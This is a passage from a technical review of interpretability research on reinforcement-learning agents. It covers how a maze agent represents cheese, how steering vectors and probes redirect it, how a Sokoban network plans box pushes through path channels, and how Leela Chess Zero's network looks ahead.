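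Across 200 mazes, resampling the channels from a maze with the cheese in a different place changed the mouse's most likely action at the decision square in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The location of the cheese therefore accounts for much of the channels' effect on the choice. The 11% suggests that the channels also carry other information that affects the choice, though less strongly.

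A second measurement is less favourable. Mini and colleagues averaged the change in action probabilities over every free square in 30 mazes, and included 11 randomly chosen channels for comparison:

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 randomly chosen channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

As predicted, only the cheese-tracking channels were more disruptive when the cheese was in a different place. But keeping the cheese in the same place removed less than a third of their effect. Mini and colleagues acknowledge that they would expect a larger reduction if the channels carried only the cheese's location. They suspect that they had picked channels with unusually large effects in general. The average also doesn't show where the changes occur. The mouse has little to decide in a corridor, so a large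 change at the one fork that matters would hardly affect the average.

### Redirecting the mouse with one activation

If positive activation in channel 55 marks the cheese, inserting some by hand should attract the mouse. Mini and colleagues set a single activation in the channel to +5.5, a value they had tuned on one maze, and let the rest of the network run as usual. This change to one activation out of 32,768 often retargeted the mouse, which went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese.

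Editing activations did not work everywhere, and the mouse was harder to send to places far from the path between its starting point, at the bottom left, and the top-right corner. Asked in the comments about the largest mazes, one of the team guessed that editing about 11 activations would send the mouse to the top-left corner roughly half the time and to the bottom-right corner 14% of the time.

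To measure retargeting properly, Mini and colleagues took the direct path from the start to a target square and computed

P_path = (π(a₀|s₀) × π(a₁|s₁) × … × π(aₜ₋₁|sₜ₋₁))^(1/t),

where t is the number of steps and π(a|s) is the probability that the policy takes the correct step a from square s. They call this the normalised path probability. Suppose a path has four steps, and the mouse takes the first three with probability 0.9 and the last with probability 0.1. The chance of walking it without a wrong move is about 7%. The normalised path probability is the fourth root of that, 0.52. Taking the root makes short and long paths comparable, since a path on which every step has probability 0.9 scores 0.9 at any length.

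The researchers removed the cheese from mazes of 13 × 13 squares and aimed the mouse at every open square in turn. The average probability of each step along the path to the target was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. These per-step probabilities are not success rates. If every step of a 20-step path had a probability of 0.647, the mouse would walk straight to the target about once in 6,000 attempts. At 0.695, it would do so about once in 1,450, so a small difference per step can add up over a long path. Both figures understate how often the mouse reaches the target, because it can wander and still arrive.

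Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has cheese-seeking mechanisms besides the 11 channels. That is likely, because they found the channels by eye in one layer. But part of the difference may come from the edits themselves, since a single large number only crudely imitates the pattern that real cheese produces.

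### Subtracting the cheese and adding the corner

Mini and colleagues also steered the mouse with vectors that cover the whole layer. To make a cheese vector, they recorded the layer's activations with the mouse at its starting square, removed the cheese from the image, recorded them again, and took the difference:

v_cheese = h(maze with cheese) − h(same maze without cheese).

Subtracting v_cheese at the starting square just restores the activations of a maze without cheese. Mini and colleagues found that the same fixed vector kept working as the mouse moved. In 100 mazes, subtracting it at every step made the mouse much less likely to turn towards the cheese at the decision square. When they tried random numbers of a similar size as a control, the mouse's movements became somewhat incoherent instead.

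To steer the mouse toward the top-right corner, the researchers altered a maze so that the mouse could reach a higher square at the top right, then subtracted the activations for the original maze from those for the altered one. Adding this top-right vector made the mouse more likely to head for the corner. Subtracting the cheese vector and adding the top-right vector at the same time produced both effects.

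Each vector works in only one direction. Adding the cheese vector doesn't make the mouse more likely to go to the cheese, and subtracting the top-right vector doesn't make it less likely to go to the corner. If the vectors measured how strongly the network favours each destination, we would expect adding and subtracting them to have opposite effects. Mini and colleagues offer a simpler explanation for the cheese vector, which is that subtracting it hides the cheese from the rest of the network. Adding it has no effect because the network has already detected the cheese.

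Two further results support this. In many mazes, though not all, subtracting the vector had the same effect on the mouse's behavior as removing the cheese. A cheese vector from one maze also worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position, whereas a general liking for cheese would not depend on where the cheese was.

### Belief or desire?

The main objection to calling any of this a goal came from a commenter on the original post. Mini and colleagues had described channel 55 as part of the mouse's motivation to seek cheese, and the commenter asked why it wasn't just the mouse's belief about where the cheese is. Moving the cheese should change the mouse's picture of the maze but not its desire for cheese.

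The team defended their description in two replies. In one, they explained that "cheese-seeking motivation" is shorthand for the part of the network's computation that draws the mouse to a place, and that this place moves with the cheese if there is any. Channel 55 is part of the motivation under this definition because it supplies the place. They added that any motivation must eventually break down into steps that don't look like motivation, so it isn't surprising to find a piece that only records a location.

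The other reply was that the channels have different functions. Editing channel 88 has much the same effect as editing channel 55, but editing channel 42 affects the mouse only in certain parts of the maze. If each channel starts a computation that favours cheese under slightly different conditions, the 11 channels are not just copies of one belief.

The first reply is right about the whole circuit, but it doesn't make the channels evidence of what the mouse wants. Every successful edit to them can be described as changing where the network registers cheese. The mouse then acts as it would if the cheese were really there, which sometimes means ignoring it. When Mini and colleagues inserted activations from a maze where the cheese was far from the corner, the mouse usually headed for the corner anyway. So the edits changed one input to the choice between cheese and corner, but not the rule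 for choosing.

The second reply could support a stronger conclusion, because a channel that promoted cheese-seeking only in some situations would contain part of that rule. But Mini and colleagues said at the time that they did not yet deeply understand how the rest of the network used any of these channels and could not reliably steer with channel 42, so the difference between the channels would need further study.

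The commenter explained why the distinction matters in practice. If a mouse walks to wherever it registers cheese, a false belief can send it anywhere. But if an agent makes complicated plans, no one would know which false belief would get it to, say, put the red balls in the blue basket, so controlling it would require editing what it values. The team agreed, and said that this kind of control was not their main interest.

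A more informative edit would make the mouse pass up cheese that the network still locates correctly, or take the long detour it normally avoids. Weakening the channels does neither. Setting channel 55 to zero slightly reduced cheese-seeking and had no other visible effect, but making the cheese harder to see would have done the same.

Still, the mouse's route depends on the channels, so reaching the corner can't be its only objective. The channels also tracked the cheese in places where it never lay during training. The mouse is therefore unlikely to pass up distant cheese only because the network fails to detect it, although a weaker signal in those places might still play a part.

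### What sends the mouse to the corner

The cheese's location is not enough to predict when the mouse will prefer the corner. The channels can mark the cheese correctly in both of the mazes with detours, yet the mouse goes for it in only one. An observer who reads the cheese's position from channel 55 still needs the regression, or something like it, to predict which way the mouse will turn, and the regression itself came from watching the mouse.

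Later in 2023, another researcher looked for the choice closer to the network's output, in the last convolutional layer. The researcher compared two mazes that differed by a single wall, placed so that the path to the cheese led up in one and right in the other. The total activation of channel 121 was much higher in the maze where the path led up. In random mazes with the cheese in its training region, it was also high when the mouse had to go up to reach the cheese.

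With the cheese elsewhere, a high total still meant that the mouse would go up, which it did about 95% of the time. But the cheese usually wasn't in that direction. Channel 73 did the same job for going right. In mazes where its total was high and the mouse stood on a decision square, the results were:

| | Cheese in the training region | Cheese elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse goes right, and the cheese is that way | 98% | 33% |
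| Mouse goes right, and the corner is that way | 0% | 65% |
| Mouse doesn't go right | 2% | 2% |

Someone who had studied channel 73 only in training mazes would have labelled it "the cheese is to the right". That label would have been almost perfectly accurate there but wrong about two times in three in the new mazes. "Go right" is a better description in both settings, but it doesn't explain why the mouse should go right.

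The researcher then set channel 121 to zero in 1,000 smaller mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner. The mouse found the cheese in 52% of them, up from 40%. This confirms that the channel pushes the mouse upwards, but it doesn't show that the mouse sought cheese more strongly. The mouse starts at the bottom left and rarely needs to go up to reach the bottom right, so anything that weakened its tendency to go up would help it find the cheese.

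Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, examined a maze network from the same family and found that the mouse tended to head towards the corner even when the maze had no cheese. In one of these mazes, it went up with a probability of more than 80%. To test whether it simply preferred going up, they built a maze where it could go up or take a left turn that brought it closer to its destination. It turned left with a probability of 96%.

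They also considered whether the corner might be a stop on the way to the cheese, as it would be if the mouse's objective were "go to the top right and get the cheese there". When they put the mouse in the top-right corner with the cheese elsewhere, it moved towards the cheese with a probability of less than 10%. This counts against the mouse always going on from the corner to the cheese, but they tested this in only one maze, and the cheese was outside the region where the mouse had learned to find it.

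### Agents with more than one thing to fetch

The dedicated cheese channels may exist because the agent had only one object to find. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a master's thesis from the University of Cape Town, describes a smaller network trained on a maze game called Heist. The agent has to collect a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, to open the locks between it and a gem. When the experimenter removed the locks, the agent could walk straight to the gem, but it still went for the blue key first 93% of the time.

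The same channels in this network responded to all four objects, at different levels of activation. Adding 4.8 to every activation in one layer made the agent go for the green key first 94% of the time, and it could still navigate the maze. Large negative shifts sent it to the red key at most 52% of the time. No one could have predicted which number would select which key, and shifts this crude may push the network into states that it never enters on its own.

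The network also had strongly negative activations at the parts of the maze that the agent had yet to visit, and these faded once the agent had collected the object there. When the experimenter set these activations to zero in three arms of a cross-shaped maze, the agent went to the remaining arm every time. Zero is within the normal range, so this is better evidence than the shifts. But the agent avoided a zeroed arm whatever lay in it, and a key disappears from the maze once collected. The activations could therefore represent that a place is worth visiting or only that it contains something, so the belief-or-desire objection applies to them as it does to channel 55.

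A similar search in a more complicated game found no usable goal representation in the activations. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* reports on a 5-million-parameter network that plays Craftax, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft. Probes on the activations could predict which item the agent would gather or make next, but probes given only the game's description of the scene did about as well. Adding the probes' vectors to the activations did not make the agent pursue other goals.

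Changing the weights did make the agent perform new tasks. The experimenter trained copies of the agent further on new rewards, such as one for killing cows, and then moved the most-changed weights into the original network. Moving between 500 and 50,000 weights was enough to make the original network as good at the new task as the retrained copy. This is consistent with a standing preference being stored in the weights and never appearing as a varying activation. The experimenter more cautiously suggests that the transplant may have strengthened reflexes for killing cows, with no long-range planning behind them.

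### Predicting preferences from training

None of these studies explains why an agent comes to prefer one target to another, which depends partly on how easily the network picks out each target's features. Langosco and colleagues' other mouse, which chose the yellow gem over the red line, seemed to favour colour over shape. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained more than 1,000 agents on a simplified version of that task and traced the preference to how the agents had learned to detect the object. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses the same effect deliberately. Its mazes contain cheese and a dish, and only the cheese earns a reward, but the input encodes the dish's position several times to make agents more likely to learn to seek the dish.

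Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied such preferences systematically, using behaviour alone. They trained 298 agents to find objects such as a red cross or a black ring, some of them on one object and then another. They then gave each agent a choice between every pair of 24 objects, 100 times per pair. If an agent's preferences are coherent, each object should have a score such that

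P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score(A) − score(B))).

Scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object was chosen more often in 89.7% of the remaining pairs. Training did not require choices to be this predictable, because each training maze had a single goal object and the reward did not constrain how an agent would choose between new pairs of objects. Shape generally influenced these agents' choices more than colour did, the reverse of what Langosco and colleagues saw.

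Brown and Young could also predict an agent's preferences from its training history. In their model, an object's score is the sum of its features' values, and training on an object raises those values until the score reaches a fixed target. Suppose the target is 2 and all features are equally easy to learn. Training on a red cross gives "red" and "cross" a value of 1 each. A black cross then starts with a score of 1 from "cross", so training on it adds only 0.5 each to "cross" and "black". The red cross now scores 2.5 and the black cross 2, so the agent prefers the red cross even though it was trained on the black cross last.

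The real agents showed the same tendencies. Values from the first stage of training persisted, and shared features grew stronger and held back the learning of new ones. In the full model, some features can also be easier to learn than others, and training on one feature can affect the value of another. The model predicted the choices of agents trained in two stages even when Brown and Young fitted it only to agents trained in one stage.

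A model of this kind would show how much the cheese matters to the mouse relative to the corner, which the cheese-tracking channels do not show. But it describes the mouse's choices rather than the mechanism that produces them. Ten numbers can predict what a network of 4.8 million parameters will choose even if none of those numbers exists inside the network.

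## A Sokoban agent that plans its box pushes

Knowing where the maze mouse's network registered the cheese was not enough to predict which way the mouse would turn. In Sokoban, a game that demands more foresight, researchers have read an agent's route before the agent moves. The agent has to push four boxes onto four target squares on an 8 × 8 board with walls. When it steps into a box, the box moves one square in the same direction, unless a wall or another box is in the way. The agent can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and one careless push can make a level impossible to solve.

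The agent is a Deep Repeating ConvLSTM, or DRC, a design that Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It has three recurrent layers, which carry activations over from one move to the next, and it runs through all three layers three times before each move. Researchers call each pass a tick. Each layer has 32 channels, and each channel is a grid that matches the board, so every square has 32 activations in each layer. Small filters compute these activations and carry most information from one square to its neighbours.

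The network learned from reward alone, without being given a model of how boxes move or a procedure for searching through possible moves. It received +10 for solving a level, +1 for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing one off, and a small penalty for every step. Yet it rivals agents that have search built in, and it does better with more time. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke et al., 2024) reports that making a DRC stand still for six steps at the start of each level raised its success rate on medium-difficulty levels by 4.7%. An agent that planned would benefit from extra time in this way, but the result doesn't show what its plans are.

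### Reading the plan square by square

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained a DRC that solved 97.3% of new levels, then looked for its plans. They guessed that the network would store a plan as a map, with information about the agent's future moves attached to each square. They tested for two concepts:

- Agent approach direction is whether the agent will step onto the square again and, if so, from which direction it will next do so.
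- Box push direction is whether the agent will push a box off the square again and, if so, in which direction the next one will go.

Each concept has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. The correct values depend on what the agent goes on to do, so Bush and colleagues could assign them only after it had finished a level. A probe that identifies them correctly from earlier activations is predicting the agent's future behaviour.

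For each square, they gave a linear probe the square's 32 activations in one layer. For comparison, they trained another probe only on what the square held, such as a wall, box or target. The agent never revisits most squares, so a probe could be right most of the time by always predicting "never". They therefore used the F1 score. For "up", for example, it combines the fraction of the probe's "up" predictions that are correct with the fraction of true "ups" it finds. They averaged the scores for the five possible answers, giving each the same weight, so a perfect probe scores 1.

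| What the probe receives | Agent approach direction | Box push direction |
|---|---|---|
| Third-layer activations, one square | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| The board, one square | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Third-layer activations, 3 × 3 squares | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| The board, 3 × 3 squares | 0.46 | 0.52 |

This comparison is useful because no one could plan a route from the contents of a single square. The probe on the activations also sees only one square, so information about distant boxes and walls must have reached that square through the network's own computation. Widening the view to 3 × 3 squares roughly doubled the scores of the probes on the board but helped the probes on the activations much less. This suggests that the network stores most of its plan for each square at that square.

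Bush and colleagues also tested whether the network stores a list of upcoming moves, such as "left, left, up, right". They trained probes on all of a layer's activations to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead. These probes had 64 times as many parameters as the one-square probes but did only slightly better than probes given the board. The network's plan is therefore more like arrows drawn on a map, which can show a route for every box without showing which box the agent will push first.

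### Telling a poor planner from a different objective

If the network works out its plans gradually, they should improve when it has more time. Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks, and read its plan after each tick. Over those ticks, the plans became better predictions of what the agent later did.

They also built 80 levels to show why time matters. In each, a box stands next to a target at the entrance to a corridor, and another box and target are at the far end. Pushing the nearby box straight onto its target blocks the corridor and makes the level unsolvable. With corridors two squares long, the agent solved at least half the levels without extra time. With corridors of 4, 10 and 14 squares, it needed one, two and three extra steps, respectively, to solve at least half.

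The decoded plans explain the delay. In the longest corridors, the agent initially planned to push the nearby box onto its target, while a second part of the plan grew backwards from the far end of the corridor. When this second part reached the entrance, the plan changed, and the agent moved the nearby box out of the way instead.

In a larger set of 200 such levels, the agent solved none without extra time and the vast majority with it. Someone who had seen only the failures might have concluded that its objective was to get a box onto the nearest target, since it did so even though this kept it from solving the level. Its plans suggest that it hadn't finished working out the consequences. Bush and colleagues tested this by adding the missing part of the plan, an arrow leading the agent into the corridor, to the second layer's activations. This often made the agent solve the level without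 extra time.

Plan-reading is especially useful here for inferring the agent's objective. Arghal and colleagues warned that an agent that can't reach a target looks much like one that isn't trying to. In the corridor levels, researchers could supply the missing step and see what the agent did. It gave up an immediate reward to finish the level, which is evidence against "get a box onto a target as soon as possible" as its objective.

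### Making the agent follow a different plan

Bush and colleagues then tested whether the agent follows the plans that the probes decode. A probe has a vector w for each of its five answers. To put an arrow on a square, they added the corresponding vector to the activations g at that square:

g′ = g + w.

Bush and colleagues used levels with a short route and a long one. In one set of 200, the agent had to walk to a region that contained all the boxes and targets. In another set of 200, it had to push one box to a target, while the other three boxes were already next to theirs. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. The researchers added the probe vector for "never" at the squares on the short route and the vector for a direction at the start of the long one. They counted an intervention as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control,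 they used vectors of similar size from probes with random weights.

| Layer edited | Agent's route: trained probes | Agent's route: random probes | Box's route: trained probes | Box's route: random probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The agent clearly uses these representations, but the controls for its own route are weaker than the averages suggest. In the third layer, the random probes' success rates had a standard deviation of 37.9 percentage points, so some random vectors must have worked quite often. This may be because the levels offer only two routes, and anything that disrupts the short one can send the agent down the other. The box result in the third layer has a much cleaner control. Each set of 200 levels also contains only 25 designs, each in eight orientations.

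Every success ended with all the boxes on targets, so the edits changed how the agent moved the boxes but not where it took them. They show that the agent follows its plans, but not what makes it plan routes to the targets.

In their 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues came closer to testing the destination by training a probe to predict which target the agent would fill next. The probe had an F1 score of 0.54. Edits based on it, meant to change where the agent was taking a box, changed its behaviour as intended in at most 13.2% of cases and were far less successful than edits meant to change its route. The network may still represent its next target, because the probe may have found the wrong activations.

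### The channels that hold the plan

Taufeeque and colleagues' agent is a separate network with the same design as Bush and colleagues'. It trained for about two billion steps, with a penalty of 0.1 per step instead of 0.01. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2026), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues later found they could read this network's plans without a probe. An earlier version of the paper appeared as *Interpreting learned search* (2025).

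They inspected all 96 channels by hand and identified 59 path channels. Of these, 20 track boxes, 10 track the agent and 29 combine several directions. A high activation at a square in a "box right" channel means that when a box is on that square, the agent will push it right. Some channels cover roughly the next 10 moves, and others cover moves about 10 to 50 steps ahead.

This division lets the network plan for two boxes that must cross the same square in different directions. Suppose the agent will push one box rightward across a square and later push another downward across it. A short-term channel holds "right" at that square while a long-term channel holds "down". Once the agent has pushed the first box away, "down" moves into a short-term channel.

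To find out how much the agent relies on these channels, Taufeeque and colleagues erased their memory. At every step, they replaced the activations in a group of channels with those that the network would compute from the previous view of the board alone, starting from a blank state. The channels could still respond to the board, but they couldn't build up a plan over several steps. The solve rate fell as follows:

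| Channels without long-term memory | Drop in solve rate |
|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
| The other 37 channels | 10.5% |
| 37 path channels chosen at random | 41.3% |

Erasing more channels might do more damage whatever they contain, so the random sample was needed to compare equal numbers of channels. In that comparison, erasing path channels still did about four times as much damage as erasing the others. But the other channels also contribute something, and Taufeeque and colleagues could not label 21 of them.

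### Why a good probe can be a poor lever

Taufeeque and colleagues also edited the channels directly to make the agent take a different action, and compared the results with those of their 2024 probes. They counted an edit as successful if it could produce any suitable alternative move.

| Edited representation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Channels that hold the next action for the whole board | 99.7% |
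| Box path channels | 86.3% |
| Box probe | 82.5% |
| Agent path channels | 53.2% |
| Agent probe | 20.7% |

The most effective channels control the agent's next move almost perfectly, but they are the least informative about its objective, because a move such as "go up" is consistent with any objective that requires it. The same was true of the channels near the output of the maze network.

The path channels have only a small advantage over the probe for boxes, where the ranges of uncertainty overlap, but a large one for the agent's own movements. The agent probe predicted those movements fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.72, but gave researchers little control over them. The path channels give more control, although they too affect the next move only when the agent isn't pushing a box.

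Taufeeque and colleagues think the probes scored lower because they relied partly on channels that merely correlate with the plan. A probe learns to use any activation that helps it predict, even if the rest of the network doesn't use it. Suppose channel A holds the plan and later layers read it, while channel B usually rises and falls with A but no later layer reads it. If A is noisy, a probe can predict better by combining the two, perhaps with weights p of 0.6 for A and 0.8 for B.

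Suppose the probe's output is 0 and a researcher wants to raise it to 5. The smallest edit to the activations h that does this is

h′ = h + p(5 − p·h) / ‖p‖²,

which adds 3 to A and 4 to B. The probe then gives the desired answer. But if A has to rise by 5 before the agent changes course, the agent will carry on as before. Checking the edit with the same probe would wrongly suggest that it had changed the plan.

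Taufeeque and colleagues summarise their result as probes finding "a predictive, not causal representation". That is too strong for the box probe, which often changed the agent's actions. In the 2024 tests, its success rate was 82.5% when any alternative push that didn't obviously ruin the level was enough, and 49.3% on average without that allowance. The summary fits the agent probe much better, since its average success rate was 7.1%.

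### How the network finds a route

The 2026 paper also explains how the path channels come to hold a workable plan. The explanation relies on kernels, the small grids of weights through which one channel influences another. The network does four things, often at the same time:

1. It draws the first arrows at the boxes, the targets and the agent.
2. It extends them. Some kernels continue an arrow in a straight line, and weaker ones turn a corner. Routes grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets until they meet.
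3. It prunes dead ends. Walls produce negative activations, which the extension kernels pass back along the route, weakening it.
4. It chooses between routes. Where two directions compete at the same square, each suppresses the other, and the stronger one survives.

In one large level, for instance, a route grows backwards from the target and reaches a square where it could continue straight or turn. The straight-line kernels are stronger, so the route continues straight, turns later and runs into a wall. Negative activation then spreads back to the junction and weakens the straight route, which lets the route that turns at the junction grow until it meets the route from the box.

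When Taufeeque and colleagues made the negative activations at the wall positive, the network didn't backtrack, and its plan went straight through the wall. They repeated this intervention on moves from 512 levels, when part of a plan had been about to fade. It kept the plan from fading in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels and 48.9% in the short-term ones. The short-term rate may be lower because negative activations in those channels have other functions, such as suppressing competing directions.

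The researchers tested how the network chose between two equally good routes in one level. Normally, one route quickly suppressed the other. After they cut the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active. They also examined four more networks trained from different random starting weights. All had path channels and extension kernels, and most showed the same competition between directions.

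In the 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not search by generating several plans and choosing the one with the highest value. They had looked for a value attached to each plan and found none. The later analysis revises this conclusion by showing that the network does compare alternatives, but square by square, through the strength of competing arrows.

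### A value signal that leaves out the cost of walking

Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the path activations work like a learned value function, specifically Q(s,a), because each one corresponds to taking a certain action at a certain square. Targets raise the activations along routes that lead to them, and obstacles lower them. When routes conflict, the network generally chooses the one with higher activations, so the activations help determine what the agent does.

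If they were the Q-values of the training reward, however, they would be lower for longer routes. Suppose that one box is left and the agent can deliver it in 7 steps or 13. The last step earns 11 points, 1 for the box and 10 for the level, and each step costs 0.1. With the training discount of 0.97, a route of n steps is worth

11 × 0.97ⁿ⁻¹ − 0.1 × (1 + 0.97 + … + 0.97ⁿ⁻¹),

which is about 8.5 for the short route and 6.5 for the long one. Most of the difference comes from having to wait longer for the final reward, and less than a quarter from the charge for extra steps. An accurate value function would include both.

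Taufeeque and colleagues find that the path activations don't capture the length of a plan at all. The agent still usually takes the shorter route, because routes grow only a few squares per tick. A short route therefore tends to connect the box to the target first, and it then suppresses competing routes before they are complete.

This explanation predicts that a long route should be able to beat a short one if it has less left to complete than it normally would. To test this, Taufeeque and colleagues built a level in which a box could reach its target by a route of 13 squares or one of 7. They wrote both routes into the network's starting activations, leaving the last two squares of each blank. Both routes then reached the target, but the longer one arrived with higher activations and suppressed the shorter one, and the agent took the longer route.

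When they left three squares of the long route blank and two of the short one, the network selected the short route. A one-square lead was therefore enough to reverse the result, even though the route lengths had not changed. They conclude that the network favours the plan closer to completion, which is usually also the shorter plan.

The experiment counts against a strong preference for short routes in the final comparison, since with such a preference the short route should have won when both routes had two squares left to fill. But the experiment used only one level, and the long route won because its activations happened to be stronger. A better test would use many levels in which the longer route has two squares left to fill and the shorter route has three. If completion determines the choice, the longer route should usually win.

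Other evidence suggests that the network can abandon a route it has chosen. In the 2024 experiments, the agent usually switched to a better plan when researchers stopped the edits that forced it to follow a worse one. But those edits changed only the square where the box or agent was, so they may never have produced a complete alternative route. Bush and colleagues also show that their agent plans successfully in levels where walls disappear partway through and open better routes. A network that always kept its first complete plan would have trouble with these levels.

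### A different objective, or the same one in another form?

The agent's objective arguably differs from the training reward. The agent favours whichever route is closest to completion, even though the shortest route earns the most reward. Taufeeque and colleagues take this view, writing that the network's value function departs from the training reward, "albeit in benign ways".

One could also say that the agent prefers short routes and carries out this preference through the race between routes. A chess player who examines short combinations first, and plays the first one that works, tends to win quickly without counting moves. The starting activations in the experiment were also artificial, because a 13-square route would not normally be nearly complete while a 7-square route had just as much left to complete.

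Both descriptions predict the agent's choices in most ordinary levels, but only the race explains what happens when someone interferes with the search. Both also say that the agent is trying to get boxes onto targets, and they differ only on how it weighs this against the length of the route. It would be a stretch to call this goal misgeneralisation, since the agent took the longer route only after researchers had edited its activations.

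The agent takes short routes more readily than long ones, but its value signal doesn't fall as routes get longer. Someone who relied on the signal alone would have misjudged the trade-off, because the signal suggests that distance doesn't matter to the agent. In the corridor example, an incorrect discount led to inferring a step penalty that the reward function did not contain. Here, the reader would miss a penalty that was in the training reward and that the agent usually acts as if it were avoiding.

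Someone watching the agent would make a different mistake. After correctly inferring that it usually takes the shorter route, they would wrongly expect it to do so in the level with the planted routes. They also couldn't tell where the preference came from. The step penalty and the discount both favour short routes, and so does the network's design, because information takes longer to spread along a longer path. A DRC might therefore favour short routes even if its reward did not.

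The agent's pacing shows that the penalty for each step did affect what it learned, though the pacing looks like indifference to that penalty. At the start of a level, the agent often walks in a circle without touching a box, and loses 0.1 reward for every step. Taufeeque and colleagues found in 2024 that its plans improve faster while it paces. When they made it stand still for six steps first, about 75% of the early circles disappeared.

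The researchers then retrained the network with an option to stand still, which carried a smaller penalty than moving. The smaller they made that penalty, the more often the agent stood still instead of walking in circles, while the total time it spent stalling stayed roughly the same. Training had made the agent sensitive to the step penalty, even though that penalty doesn't appear in the path activations.

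On boards much larger than those in training, the path activations fade as a route gets longer. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied certain weights by 1.2, the activations travelled further and the agent solved large levels that it had previously failed. In one family of zigzag levels, the largest board it could solve grew from 15 × 15 to 25 × 25. The agent had apparently failed because its plan faded before reaching the target, rather than because it discounted distant rewards.

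The network also has a critic, trained to predict the expected reward, and its output does reflect the length of the plan. In the 2024 paper, probes on a whole layer explained 97.7% to 99.7% of the variation in the critic's output. Taufeeque and colleagues think these probes were indirectly counting the squares the agent planned to visit, since that number almost fully determines how much reward is left. When they tried to read values at individual squares, they found no sign of separate values for competing plans.

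The critic's value estimate is therefore easy to decode and close to the training reward, but it doesn't determine which route the agent chooses. *From Memories to Maps* (2025) reports a similar result in a transformer that learns to navigate new environments from its recent experience. In open grids, probes could decode the value of each position with high accuracy, but the agent did not use differences in value to decide where to go.

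### Is the agent a learned optimiser?

The Sokoban research began partly as a search for learned optimisers, networks that search internally for outputs that score well on an objective they explicitly represent. *Pacing Outside the Box* (2024), the research organisation FAR.AI's account of the work, describes a longer-term aim of detecting such networks automatically, understanding their goals and changing those goals where necessary. Taufeeque and colleagues later concluded that learned optimisers that act as agents do exist, citing their network's planning process and learned value function as evidence.

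The evidence for the search is strong. The network extends several routes, abandons those that hit walls and chooses between the rest, and interventions on each of these stages have the expected effects. But Taufeeque and colleagues can't explain when the agent switches from one box to another, or why moving the agent one square sometimes changes which plan it chooses.

The evidence for an explicitly represented objective is weaker. The path activations measure how strongly the network supports each part of a route, but the route's purpose comes from the weights that start routes at targets and boxes. Whether these weights count as an explicit objective depends on how strictly one reads the definition. The abstract of *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* cautiously describes a "planning-like algorithm" with part of a transition model and doesn't mention a value function.

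The number of objectives the search could serve also matters. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, a report on earlier work that led to the Sokoban project, describes a network that can connect any two points in a maze. The report calls the network "technically a learned optimizer", but adds that the range of goals it can pursue is very limited. The Sokoban network's search is more elaborate, but it may also be specialised for one kind of goal, joining boxes to targets.

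Researchers could learn more by editing the channels that mark targets so that they mark an empty square instead. If the network then built a route backward from that square and the agent pushed a box there, the same search would have worked for a new destination. But the agent might have mistaken the square for a target, just as the maze mouse may have mistaken an empty square for one with cheese.

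## A chess network whose evaluation and chosen move disagree

The Sokoban agent usually followed the plans that researchers decoded from it. The neural network in Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine, also represents its own future moves, but in thousands of positions it represents a winning line and then chooses a different move. In these positions, its estimate of who will win usually favours the winning line over the chosen move. An observer who relied on only one of these signals could easily misjudge the network's objective.

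### One network with two outputs

Leela normally combines its network with a search through possible moves. Most of the experiments below use the network alone, which takes in a position and outputs a probability for every legal move in a single pass. The network still plays well without search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) reports that a bot using only the move probabilities of a slightly smaller Leela network reached a rating above 2600 on the chess website Lichess, below the best human players but far above most amateurs.

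Leela's network is a transformer, the design behind most language models. Its tokens are the 64 squares of the board instead of pieces of text, and it keeps 768 activations for each square. It has 15 layers, numbered 0 to 14. Each layer has 24 attention heads, which move information between squares, followed by a feed-forward part, which processes each square separately.

Two output components then read the result:

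- The policy head gives each legal move a probability, using the activations at the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on.
- The value head estimates the probabilities that the player to move will win, draw or lose.

The policy and value heads learned from different targets. Leela trains on games against itself, in which a search chooses every move. The search tries out moves, evaluates the resulting positions with a network, and returns most often to the moves that look best. The policy head learns to predict the share of visits each move received, and the value head learns to predict the result of the game. The value head therefore tracks the training reward, as a critic does, while the policy head imitates the search.

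### Evidence that the network looks ahead

Jenner and colleagues wanted positions that would be hard for the network to solve without considering future moves. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move, and discarded those that a much smaller Leela network solved easily. From the rest, they kept the roughly 22,500 puzzles in which the full network gave each of the player's correct moves a probability of at least 50% and the opponent's reply was fairly obvious.

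In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only response is to take it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4, which is the third move counting both players' turns. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network would store information about this third move at its target square, h4.

To test this with activation patching, they made a small change to each position, such as adding a pawn, that spoiled the winning move in a way the smaller network barely registered. They then copied activations from the altered position into the original, one square and one layer at a time, and measured how far this lowered the log-odds of the correct move,

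log(p / (1 − p)),

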